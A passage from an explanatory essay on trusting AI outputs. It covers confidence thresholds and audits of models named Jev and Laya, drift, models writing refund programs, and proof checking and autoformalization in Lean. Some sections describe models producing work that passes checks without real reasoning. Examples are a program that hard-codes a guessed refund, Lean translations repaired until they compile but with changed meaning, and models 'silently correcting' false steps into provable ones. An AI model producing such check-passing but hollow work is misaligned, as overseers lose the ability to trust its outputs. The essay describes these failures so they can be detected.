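Learn then Test often found no acceptable threshold. At the 5% limit, it found one in only 10 of 47 settings. Taking the probability at face value can also be too cautious. On one set of prompts with a 15% limit, Jev's face-value threshold let through 68.7% of the harmless prompts, while Learn then Test let through 96.8% and stayed within the limit.

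Brom's October 2026 audit covers Jev and five versions of Laya, two of which had further training on the task. Its main data are requests to a voice assistant, such as asking for the weather, and the model has to pick each request's intent from five options. To know the true accuracy above a threshold, Brom treated 2,000 labelled requests as if they were all the requests that exist. A program drew a sample, typically of 1,000, chose a threshold on it, and checked that threshold against all 2,000. It repeated this up to 10,000 times for each combination of model, language or subject, and target.

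There were 190 such evaluations. A method failed an evaluation if its threshold clearly missed the target in more than 5% of the draws. Choosing the best threshold on the sample failed 147 of them, and Learn then Test failed none.

| | Evaluations | Passed by best on sample | Passed by Learn then Test | Automated per 1,000, best on sample | Automated per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
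| Jev | 18 | 5 | 18 | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 5 | 82 | 277 | 89 |
| Laya with further training | 90 | 32 | 90 | 737 | 652 |

Learn then Test has a perfect record partly because draws where it finds no acceptable threshold, and so does nothing, count as successes. Brom labels the 147 result exploratory, meaning the analysis was not fixed before the data were seen. But the result agrees with the theory's prediction and with Messoudi and Mansar's independent test, so there is little reason to doubt it.

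Brom also tried a Bayesian lower bound that picks the lowest threshold that passes, even if a stricter one fails. On average, it automated more answers than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none. However, it has no guarantee, and it clearly failed one evaluation. On the main data, the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, which limits how strict a threshold can be. About three quarters of its answers to the voice requests had a probability of 1.00, and no threshold can separate those answers. In Portuguese, 724 of the 728 answers with a probability of 1.00 were right. TypeSafe AI's documentation says that outcomes given a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", but this is true only allowing for rounding, since 0.995 can be rounded to 1.00.

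If a task is too hard for a model, there may be no reliable group of answers for any method to find. On LIAR2, where a model has to predict a fact-checker's six-level rating from the political claim alone, no rule accepted any answer at a 90% target. Jev was right on only 45% of its 20 most confident answers. On the coarser task of telling the false side of the scale from the true side, the 100 most confident answers were right 95% to 97% of the time.

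### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

These guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and that all cases are drawn independently. Brom tested what happens when the source changes. Brom wrote down the analysis for the tests on languages, typing errors and new requests before running it, but still calls the results exploratory.

**Languages.** Brom chose a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers, then applied it to translations of the same requests in 51 other locales (a locale is a language as used in one country). The target held in 8 of them, and Learn then Test did no better than the best threshold on the sample. Jev's calibration error was at most 0.030 in every locale, including those that missed the target. The threshold left little room for a drop in accuracy, because accuracy among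 accepted English answers was 96.2%, only 1.2 points above the target. The locales that met the target were exactly those where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English.

Choosing a separate threshold for each language requires labels in each language, and some languages need many more than others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), 500 labels were enough to certify a threshold for one decision model in every English trial but in only 12% of Khmer trials.

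**Typing errors.** Brom also chose thresholds on clean text and tested them on requests with typos, some of which had accents and punctuation removed or words swapped. Jev lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average, but it missed the 95% target in 9 of 12 conditions. Laya with further training missed it in 11. In a separate test, Brom searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests. A single typo changed 27.5% of the further-trained Laya's answers. High confidence did not prevent these changes, since the median probability of the changed answers was 0.9999.

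A version of Laya trained to detect fake Portuguese news was right about 98% of the time and met its 95% target on held-out articles. Removing the punctuation lowered its accuracy by 34 points. It had learned to rely partly on punctuation, which differed between the fake and real articles in that collection. Articles from the same collection share this difference, so no threshold test on them could have revealed the problem.

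**New requests from the same dataset.** Even a small change in the data can make a threshold unreliable. Brom took about 3,000 more voice requests in each of two languages from the same public dataset. The thresholds performed as before in four of six cases, but in the other two even Learn then Test missed its target too often. In the worse case, the accuracy of a Laya with further training fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and its thresholds for a 99% target failed in 30% of the draws instead of the permitted 5%. Some of the original requests may have been near-copies of its training data, which would explain the drop in accuracy.

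Another experiment tested the effect of drift on 9,000 requests that arrived in order. Partway through, either new topics appeared or some intents swapped labels. With a fixed model and threshold, accuracy was below 95% in 94% of the later 500-request blocks when new topics appeared, and in 96% when labels were swapped. Running Learn then Test again for every block reduced these shares to 37% and 21%, but used 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 requests, respectively.

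In this experiment, the audit's main preregistered test was whether a system that monitors accuracy and retrains itself would cost less overall than retraining at regular intervals. The system failed because it cost more after both of these changes and less only after a harmless change of language.

### Confidence and explanations

Brom tested whether Laya's confident answers come with reliable explanations. Brom ranked the words in each request by the effect of deleting them, as in the earlier deletion tests, and then removed them in that order. If the ranking is faithful to the model, the answer's probability should fall quickly.

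The correlation between an answer's probability and the speed of this fall was at most 0.38 in magnitude, and its sign varied between models. In one request, a single word accounted for almost all of a probability of 0.997. In another, with a similar probability of 0.9999, deleting any one word changed nothing because the evidence was spread over several words. Brom describes this result as a measurement, not a test of a hypothesis.

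A related test did have criteria fixed in advance. Brom rounded Laya's probabilities to two decimals, like Jev's, and calculated ranges that should contain the true effect of a word 90% of the time. The ranges contained it only 55% to 72% of the time. Customers who see only Jev's rounded probabilities therefore can't rely on such ranges either.

### How an operator can test the assumption

No test can show that next month's requests will resemble last month's, but the shop can look for signs that they won't. Before starting, it can use refunds from one period to choose its threshold and refunds from a later period to check it. It should also check large groups of requests separately, such as those in each language or with each type of discount. Adding typos to requests or removing their punctuation is an easy extra test.

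The shop should count independent cases, not rows in a table. If 59 refunds come from one bulk order, they give about as much evidence as a single case. *ThinkJev* (2026) deals with this by counting groups of related decisions instead of individual ones when it sets a threshold.

Once the system is running, somebody has to keep checking a random sample of the answers it accepts. The referred cases can't replace this sample, because they are the ones with low confidence. Brom's drift experiment checked 5% of accepted answers, or about 25 in each block of 500 requests. That is too few to notice a moderate problem quickly. If accuracy fell to 90%, there would still be a 27% chance of finding at most one error in 25 answers. The self-retraining system relied on these checks, and it typically took 1,924 requests to react to the new topics and 2,792 to the swapped labels.

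The shop does not need to wait for the checks when it knows about a change in advance. If the 600 labelled refunds all predate the £5 return fee, the shop should send every refund with a fee to the clerk until it has at least 59 of them above the threshold and the network's answers on those are all correct.

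## Answering through a program

When a refund under a threshold rule is doubtful, the clerk still sees only the network's figure. The shop can give the clerk more to look at by asking a language model to read the case and write a short program that calculates the refund, instead of just giving the refund. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out a program's instructions exactly as written, then does the arithmetic and prints the answer.

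For the lamp, the network might write four lines of Python:

```
price = 48.00
discount = 0.15
return_fee = 5.00
refund = price * (1 - discount) - return_fee
```

The interpreter works out 48 × 0.85 − 5 and returns 35.80. But the network might also have ended with this line:

```
refund = (price - return_fee) * (1 - discount)
```

That gives (48 − 5) × 0.85 = 36.55. Both programs run without error, and both amounts look plausible. The first takes the full £5 off the refund. The second applies the discount to the fee as well, so the customer pays only £4.25. Someone who saw only "36.55" would have to guess whether the fee had been discounted, but someone reading the program can tell from the position of the brackets.

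### What an inspector can do with the program

An inspector can compare each quantity with the order. If the network took the price from the wrong item, the first line contains the wrong number.

The inspector can also use algebra. For a price P, a discount d and a fee F, the two programs calculate P(1 − d) − F and (P − F)(1 − d), and the second is always larger by dF. With these terms, it therefore overpays by 15% of the fee, or 75p, whatever the price. No number of test orders could establish that about a network. If a program contained the extra term that made a wrong formula pass all the shop's tests, anyone reading the line would see it.

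Changing an input is more informative with a program than with a network. With the price set to £60, the first program returns £46 by the same steps as before. A network may switch to a different method when the price changes.

Tests can still find faults that a reader misses. For a £4 item, the first program returns a refund of −£1.60, which means the customer would owe the shop money. Adding a rule that no refund may be negative fixes this for all orders.

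Software can do some of the checking. A type checker can reject a program that subtracts £5 from a piece of text, and a unit checker can reject "price − discount", because a fraction can't be subtracted from a price in pounds. Neither would detect the misplaced brackets, since both versions of the last line produce an amount in pounds.

If the shop's terms rarely change, the network can write one program instead of a new one for each customer. A programmer can check it once and then run it on every order. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue for something similar on a far larger scale. AI would discover the methods, and ordinary code accompanied by proofs would carry them out.

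The step that translates the customer's message into these four lines is still as opaque as a bare answer, and errors in it can go unnoticed.

### From modules to programs and logic

Researchers tried a version of this on questions about pictures before language models could write useful code. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) split each question into its grammatical parts and used them to assemble a network from reusable modules, which did jobs such as recognising a dog or classifying a colour. "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" would share the module for recognising a dog. A person can read which modules are used and how they connect, but each module is itself a small neural network.

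The method was weakest at reading the question. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016), it simplified questions so much that it lost some grammatical cues. A newer survey, *Visual question answering* (2025), describes later versions that used reinforcement learning to train the planning and the modules together.

In November 2022, two papers replaced the fixed set of modules with a general programming language. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) both prompted a language model with a few questions and programs that answer them, followed by a new question, then ran the program the model wrote.

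The program can also be a set of logical formulas. Suppose the shop's terms say that faulty goods carry no return fee, and the lamp is faulty. A network can translate this as

∀x (Faulty(x) → ¬Fee(x)), Faulty(lamp)

and a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions by fixed rules, can then establish ¬Fee(lamp). Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, tested this on two sets of logic questions. With GPT-4 as the translator, it scored 26% higher than GPT-4's written reasoning on ProofWriter and about the same on FOLIO. On ProofWriter, even a 15.5-billion-parameter open model with a prover beat GPT-4's written reasoning, by 10 points.

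### How much programs helped in 2022

Both 2022 groups used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and compared three ways of getting an answer from it. The first three rows are from Gao and colleagues, and the last is from Chen and colleagues.

| Correct answers | Answer at once | Written reasoning | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSMHard, the same with larger numbers | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
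| Counting objects of one kind in a list | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| FinQA, questions on financial tables and text | 25.6% | 40.4% | 64.5% |

Gao and colleagues made GSMHard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. This makes the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning needed. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly identical reasoning for the easy and hard versions of a question, so arithmetic was the main cause of failure.

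The gain depends on the interpreter. When Codex wrote the program and also had to predict its output, it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K, little better than answering directly. Chen and colleagues also tried using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in Codex's written reasoning, but this raised its score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs run by the interpreter. They attribute the small improvement to the rigid way the calculator had to be fitted to free text.

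Models also scored higher when the variables in their code had meaningful names. When Chen and colleagues used names like a, b and c instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Variable names don't affect how the interpreter runs a program, so the loss must come from the model writing worse programs. In a similar test by Gao and colleagues, adding comments that explained the meaningless names recovered most of the loss.

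The gap on large numbers has since narrowed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Ma and colleagues tested got 81% of GSMHard right with written reasoning alone, well above Codex's score with programs.

### Newer models with code tools

Newer models can usually run code several times while working on a problem, reading each result before they continue. By 2025, this had brought the best models close to full marks on the AIME school competition. *AgentMath* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% with tools.

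Harder problems make it easier to measure how much tools help. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 329 problems that ask for an object meeting strict conditions, such as an arrangement of queens on a chessboard in which none attacks another. If no such object exists, the model has to report that. A solver checks every answer. Each model tried the problems without tools, and again with Python, constraint-solving software and up to eight rounds of code.

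| Correct answers | No tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most. It ran with extended reasoning switched off, so its "no tools" score is close to that of an answer-only network. Without tools, its answer about whether a solution existed was right for 72% of the problems, but it usually couldn't produce a solution that passed the check.

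The benchmark probably exaggerates the benefit of code, because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set, GPT-5.5's score rose only from 87.6% to 91.7% with code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. Cutting the number of rounds from eight to four lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points. All of these models date from May 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced the leaders.

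How well a model uses code depends on its training. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), tools lowered the mathematics score of one open Qwen model by 4.1 points but raised the score of a Qwen model specialised in code by 10.5 points. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that two open models made average gains of 14.0% and 14.8% after training in tool use, and that their responses became shorter.

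For an inspector, it also matters whether the code did the work. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, point out that models which mix prose and code often finish a solution in prose and then run code only to confirm it. They trained a small model, ThinC-4B, to write one brief plan and do everything after that in code. Its final answer appeared in the interpreter's output in 99.2% of attempts, compared with 88.4% and 74.3% for two models that mix prose and code. (This doesn't rule out a program that just prints an answer the network had already settled on.)

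ThinC-4B averaged 78.1% accuracy on five sets of competition problems, compared with 73.8% for a model that started from the same base but mixed prose and code.

### The same network trained to answer or to write a program

In most of these comparisons, one model switches between answering directly and writing programs, and it may have been trained more on one than the other. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, controlled for this by training two copies of the same network on the same problems, one to output answers and the other to write programs.

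The problems were puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and a new grid to change in the same way. The researchers wrote 100 programs that solve such puzzles and generate new grids for them. Language models recombined these programs into 100,000 new puzzles, each with its own program. Both networks started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers then tested them on 400 ARC puzzles that were not in their training data.

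The two networks mostly solved different puzzles. When the researchers retrained both kinds of network from different random starting points, each kind kept solving much the same puzzles, so luck in training doesn't explain the difference. In a separate test sorted by concept, programs did best on counting, and direct answers did best on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

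That result is surprising because, in theory, both networks should solve the same puzzles given unlimited training data. The network that output answers learned only from grids that programs produced, yet it had different strengths from the network that wrote programs. This is some evidence that it did not run the equivalent of those programs internally.

A program has the advantage that software can test it on the puzzle's examples before using it. The researchers sampled thousands of programs per puzzle, discarded any that failed to reproduce the examples, and used the direct answer if none were left.

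| Puzzles solved in two tries | Direct answer | Program | Program first, then direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 15.3% | 18.8% | 26.5% |
| Larger version | 43.0% | 38.0% | 56.8% |

The average person solves 60.2% of these puzzles. The larger version used up to 400,000 training puzzles and sampled 20,000 programs for each test puzzle, while the direct-answer network got extra training at test time. With only a few hundred programs per puzzle, the program-writing network solved 4% of a private test set, compared with 18% for the direct-answer network.

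A program can reproduce every example and still be wrong, like the wrong refund formulas that pass every test. About 9% of the programs that reproduced every example gave a wrong result on the new grid. A majority vote among the programs that passed would remove about half of these errors.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that by the end of 2024, all the top entries in the ARC competition combined the two approaches. The best entries using only one scored around 40%.

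Direct answers have improved greatly since then, as GPT-6 Astra's 55% on ARC-AGI-2 shows. But we can't tell from that score whether programs would still solve puzzles that direct answers miss.

### Programs that call a neural network

A decision model can't write a program, because it returns only probabilities. But a programmer can write one that calls it. Suppose the shop waives the fee for faulty goods, and the only evidence of a fault is the customer's message:

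```
faulty = ask("Is the item faulty?", message)
fee = 0 if faulty >= 0.9 else 5.00
refund = price * (1 - discount) - fee
```

Here "ask" sends the question to the decision model. If the model returns 0.91, the program pays £40.80. An inspector can see that the shop waived the fee because 0.91 is above the threshold of 0.9, but not why the model returned 0.91.

TypeSafe AI recommends this design in its documentation. To rate a start-up's pitch, for example, it advises asking separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combining the scores with a formula. A customer whose priorities change can then change a coefficient instead of rewriting the question.

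*Routing Agents with Jev and Laya* (Dubois, 2026) describes a car-rental assistant built in a similar way. A Choice question sorts each customer's message into reservations, weather, costs or general, and a few lines of ordinary code pass it to the matching agent. Any unexpected value goes to the general agent. Before the reply is sent, a yes/no question checks whether it addresses the request. The decision logic took about 285 lines. The tests used Laya, with a fixed stand-in for Jev.

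Splitting a task this way lets the shop test each question on its own. The shop can label 500 messages as faulty or not and measure accuracy, calibration and the effect of different wordings, without calculating any refunds. But if it sends several questions in one request, it should also test them together, because Delaunay found that adding a question can change the answer to another.

### How errors multiply

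Suppose a refund depends on five such questions, each answered correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the refund, the chance that the refund is right is

0.95⁵ = 0.774

or about 77%. For the whole refund to be right 95% of the time, each answer would have to be right about 99% of the time, since 0.99⁵ = 0.951. Chen and colleagues make the same point about written arithmetic, where 50 additions that are each 90% reliable give a correct total less than 1% of the time.

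Real errors are rarely independent. If the same confusing messages caused all the mistakes, 95% of refunds could still be right, compared with 75% if no two mistakes fell on the same message. Some mistakes also don't change the refund, such as a wrong answer about whether the goods are faulty on an order with no return fee.

The shop can avoid these assumptions by testing complete refunds. By the sample sizes given earlier, 59 independent refunds without an error are enough to claim 95% accuracy for the whole program. Showing 99% accuracy on each of the five questions takes 299 answers without an error per question. Testing the questions separately is still useful for finding which one went wrong.

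### When the parts contradict the whole

A program that splits a decision into stages may get a different answer from the same model than a single question would. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) measured this with Jev and the English version of Laya on 2,500 short texts from three public datasets. CLINC150 groups 150 intents into ten domains, such as banking and travel, with 15 intents in each.

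Joy compared three procedures. The first asked for the intent directly, from the full list of 150. The second asked for the domain, then for an intent within the chosen domain. The third asked for an intent within every domain and multiplied the probabilities:

P(intent) = P(domain) × P(intent, assuming that domain)

The third procedure can find an answer that the second misses. In Joy's invented example, two domains have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the best intents within them have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.90. The second procedure chooses the first domain. But multiplying each domain's probability by that of its best intent gives 0.28 for the first domain and 0.41 for the second, so the better answer is in the second.

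| Correct answers | Direct | Domain, then intent | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, CLINC150 | 91.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Jev, MASSIVE (voice requests) | 83.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Jev, TREC (types of question) | 72.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Laya, CLINC150 | 23.1% | 33.9% | 44.4% |
| Laya, MASSIVE | 23.8% | 32.9% | 33.0% |
| Laya, TREC | 28.8% | 33.4% | 34.4% |

Splitting the decision made Jev worse on all three datasets and Laya better. On CLINC150, Jev chose the right domain for 68.3% of the messages and the right intent for 94.6% of those. Its overall accuracy was therefore 64.6%, and most of the errors came from choosing the wrong domain.

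One message read, "can you help me pay my electricity bill". When asked directly for the intent, Jev gave the right one, paying a bill, a probability of 1.00. When asked for the domain, it chose "utility", a plausible label for electricity, and gave a probability of 0 to banking, where the dataset puts bill payments. The multiplied probability of the right intent was therefore 0, and the third procedure chose "calculator".

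Jev's error was partly due to the questions, which gave only the names of the domains. A person might also have put an electricity bill under utilities. A sentence defining each domain might have prevented the error, although Joy didn't test that.

Even so, the probabilities differed widely. Jev's probabilities for the 15 intents in a domain should add up to about the probability it gives for the domain itself. Joy measured the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences over all domains, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the maximum. On CLINC150, the mismatch averaged 0.35 for Jev and 0.59 for Laya.

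Laya probably gained from splitting questions because it handles long lists of options poorly. On CLINC150, shuffling the 150 options changed its direct answer in 62% of comparisons, against 6% for Jev. But splitting a question changes its wording, the number of options and their order, so the study can't isolate the cause. On MASSIVE, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its confidence became less well calibrated, with calibration error rising from 0.046 to 0.124.

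TypeSafe AI's advice is about separating independent factors, not dividing one list of labels into stages, so these results don't refute it. But they mean a company can't assume that splitting a question is harmless. Joy recommends comparing the direct and split versions on the same inputs, and testing the version that the application will use.

Li, He and Li note that code that combines contradictory probabilities can be certain to lose money. For example, the model gave 0.7 to "the customer owes the fee" and 0.6 to "the customer is exempt". At those odds, a bettor would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the fee is owed, and 60p for one worth £1 if it isn't. The two tickets cost £1.30 but always pay exactly £1 between them, so the bettor loses 30p either way.

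A model can also answer every intermediate question correctly and still give the wrong final answer. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested decision models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and asked them separately about the facts of each situation, the next sub-goal and the best action. For several models, between 32% and 64% of the wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every question about the facts and the sub-goal correctly.

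Putting the next sub-goal in the request helped most, adding 11 points for OpenAI's Decisions API and 27.5 for Torchcast-27B, an open model. But Torchcast identified the sub-goal correctly in only 60% of situations, so a program that relied on Torchcast's own sub-goals would probably gain less.

### Where programs fit badly

Programs work well when somebody can state the rule, but nobody can write a complete rule for whether a customer sounds angry. An inspector could read every line of a program that searches for "unacceptable" and counts exclamation marks, but the program would miss the anger in "Great, another broken lamp". Having a network classify the tone and pass the result to the program would leave the hard part of the decision as opaque as before.

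Images raise the same problem. A few lines of code can calculate a refund from the price on a photographed receipt, but reading that price takes a neural network. If a customer instead sends a photograph of a cracked lampshade, the program can record that the network gave "damaged in transit" a probability of 0.8, but it has no rule that connects the image's pixels to that number.

Chen and colleagues doubted that programs were the best choice for commonsense questions, and thought written reasoning suited a wider range of tasks. Li, Hu and colleagues suggested building programs from neural steps, to combine exact rules with perceptual judgements. Andreas and colleagues' modules were an early version of this. A refund program that uses a decision model to determine whether the lamp is faulty is a simple version.

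Some questions have no agreed rule. A program could answer Willison's "Good city?" by scoring schools, rents and parks and adding the scores with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Anyone could then see how much schools counted and object to it. But the interpreter would calculate the total just as exactly with any other weights, so running the program can't show which weights are right.

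## What checking a program or a proof establishes

When an interpreter runs a program, the program produces the answer. The four-line refund program is therefore a true record of how £48 became £35.80, which an explanation written after the answer may not be. But it doesn't show why the network wrote those lines, and a program can run without errors even if the network guessed the answer or misread the order.

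### A guessed answer written as a program

The network could have written this:

```
price = 48.00
discount = 0.15
return_fee = 5.00
refund = 35.80
```

The interpreter prints 35.80, but the program's first three lines have no effect on that output, so it gives an answer without the reasoning behind it.

Changing the price to £60 exposes the fault, because the program still returns £35.80 instead of £46. Software can run this test on every program without knowing the correct refund, since a refund that never changes with the price must be wrong for some orders. Software can also trace which variables feed into the last line, and here it would find none.

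A partly guessed answer is harder to detect. The line "refund = price - 12.20" gives the right amount for the lamp, and its result changes with the price but not with the discount, so the inspector should change both. The inspector can also trace each number to its source. The order and the shop's terms contain 48, 15% and 5, but not 12.20, so the network must have worked out or guessed that number before it wrote the program.

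### The right program for the wrong question

Suppose the customer writes, "I paid £48 for the lamp, after the 15% discount." The refund should be 48 − 5 = £43. If the network writes the usual program, the interpreter takes off the discount a second time and returns £35.80. Every number in the program comes from the message or the shop's terms, and changing the price or the discount changes the refund according to the formula. The program would be correct for an order where £48 was the price before the discount.

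The network makes the mistake when it translates ordinary language into code. The interpreter can't detect the mistake because it never receives the customer's message.

A clerk can look for such mistakes by having the program translated back into words and comparing the translation with the customer's message. "Take 15% off £48, then subtract £5" doesn't match a message from a customer who had already received the discount. The person or second model translating the program should not see the message, because they may repeat the customer's wording and hide the difference.

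In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) automate a longer version of this test. A language model turns a rule into logic, translates the logic back into words, and turns those words into logic again. A formal tool then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tried it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on Texas's transport code and its parks and wildlife code. Rules that failed the check had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to an automatic measure.

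Passing is therefore some evidence of a good translation, but a bad one can also pass. In the lamp example, the first program takes the discount off twice, the description says so accurately, and the second program does the same. The two programs agree because the misreading happened before the first program was written, so someone still has to compare the description with the original message.

### What a proof checker checks

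Checking a formal proof is a much stronger test of reasoning than changing a few inputs. A proof checker is software that examines a proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. Lean, a widely used proof checker, treats each theorem as a type and each proof as code that must have that type. According to *AIProver* (2026), a small trusted core called the kernel does the checking. The user also has to make sure the proof contains no placeholders, such as Lean's "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

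When software checks a proof, nobody has to trust whatever wrote it. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that this makes proofs a good use of language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Software can check very long proofs too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems that Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days. A mathematician who accepts Lean's kernel and its starting assumptions can check the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses instead of reading the proof.

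That statement still has to be the intended one. Here are two claims about the lamp in Lean:

```
example : (48 : ℚ) * (1 - 15/100) - 5 = 358/10 := by norm_num
example : ((48 : ℚ) - 5) * (1 - 15/100) = 3655/100 := by norm_num
```

The symbol ℚ makes Lean treat the numbers as fractions, and "norm_num" is a tool that does the arithmetic and builds the proof. Lean accepts both claims because both are true. Neither includes the shop's terms, so the proofs don't help decide between £35.80 and £36.55.

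A proof can be more useful when it covers every order. The shop might want to prove that no refund is negative. This is false for the original program, because a £4 item gives −£1.60. But suppose a model states the claim in Lean and writes the amounts in pence as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 340 − 500 is 0. The claim is then easy to prove, but the shop's Python program still returns −£1.60 for the £4 item.

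Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish two things that a proof checker can't establish. The first is whether the formal model matches the real code, and the error with the natural numbers was a mismatch of this kind. The second is whether the specification, the formal statement of what the code should do, matches what people want. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but its examples are convincing. In one, a benchmark team asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a data store. Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the research paper on the algorithm that Etcd uses. That specification passed every check, although it had little to do with Etcd's own code.

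A mechanical translator from code to logic reduces the first problem, because programmers can test it and fix each faulty rule once. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest running the program and the formal model on the same made-up inputs. Testing both on a single £4 order would have revealed the difference between Python's subtraction and Lean's.

### How often the translations are faithful

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple task to illustrate four of the ways a specification can be wrong. Given a sorted list and a number, the program must return the number's first position in the list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number isn't there.

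| Mistake in the specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Bans repeated numbers | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Doesn't require a sorted list | Accepts the list 3, 2, 3 |
| Doesn't allow −1 | Rejects the correct answer when looking for 24 in the first list |
| Allows any position of the number | Accepts 3 for the number 20, though its first position is 1 |

The last mistake is the most dangerous for a user because it could lead a checker to certify a program that returns wrong positions. The third would instead make a correct program fail the check.

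Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 harder tasks from programming contests, then tested each specification on the contests' official cases and on inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of tasks, other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. A language model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures that these tests found.

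Those results date from May 2026, and newer models do much better on mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that it was well-formed Lean code, and if two language models each rated its meaning at least 9 out of 10.

Repairing a statement until Lean accepts it can change its meaning. An agent built on GPT-5.2 that could use Lean's error messages to repair its work got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but only 57.7% passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that translation errors accounted for 23.8 points of that 29.5-point gap. The error messages produced most of the agent's gain in compiling, and nearly half of that gain failed the test of meaning.

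GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced without tools. It had accepted 21% of its own translations under the same conditions. The 83% figure is probably too low, because a later review classed only 4 of the two models' 54 rejected translations as real errors. Opus 5.5 did part of that review, including on its own work, so the result calls for some caution. However, Lean proved the equivalence of nine pairs of translations to which the judge had given different grades, which supports the view that the judge was often wrong.

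If the aim is to catch mistakes, a translation must keep false statements false as well as true statements true. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and having a language model introduce an error into each.

One altered step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right number is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Kimina, a model trained specifically to translate into Lean, made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four specialised models did it often, and those best at translating correct steps were the most prone to it. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it less often. The researchers suspect the cause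 is training models to produce provable statements.

Language models are also poor at finding every error in a translation. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), models had to match each phrase of a mathematical statement with its Lean counterpart and mark the mismatches. GPT-6 Astra found every error in 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. Finding one error is enough to reject a translation, but a user who repairs only the errors Astra reports will often still have a faulty translation.

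People miss such errors too. One of the study's examples is a textbook theorem about spaces over either the real or the complex numbers. The Lean version in an expert-made benchmark covered only the complex case until other experts corrected it.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to reach a verdict. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding definitions from 85 items so that no definite verdict was justified, and the best model recognised this in 28.2% of them. Refund requests will often lack necessary information too. For example, "I bought the £48 lamp in the 15% sale" leaves unclear whether £48 was the price before or after the discount. The shop has to look at the receipt, because checking the program can't recover a fact missing from the message.

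### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced the largest recent example of AI-written proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes.

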